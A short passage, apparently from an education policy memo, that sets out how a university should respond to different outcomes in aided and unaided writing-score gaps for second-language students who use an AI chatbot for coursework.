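What the university should do depends on the results. If the aided gap is 2 and the unaided gap stays at 8, students are getting the help they need with coursework but not learning from it, so the money should go to for-credit English classes that departments promote. If the unaided gap grows, the university should set its chatbot to explain errors before correcting them and test whether this helps. If both gaps shrink, it can keep the tools as they are and spend less on policing them. If the unaided gap shrinks in the untimed score but not in the timed one, second-language students understand as much as their classmates and need longer exams.
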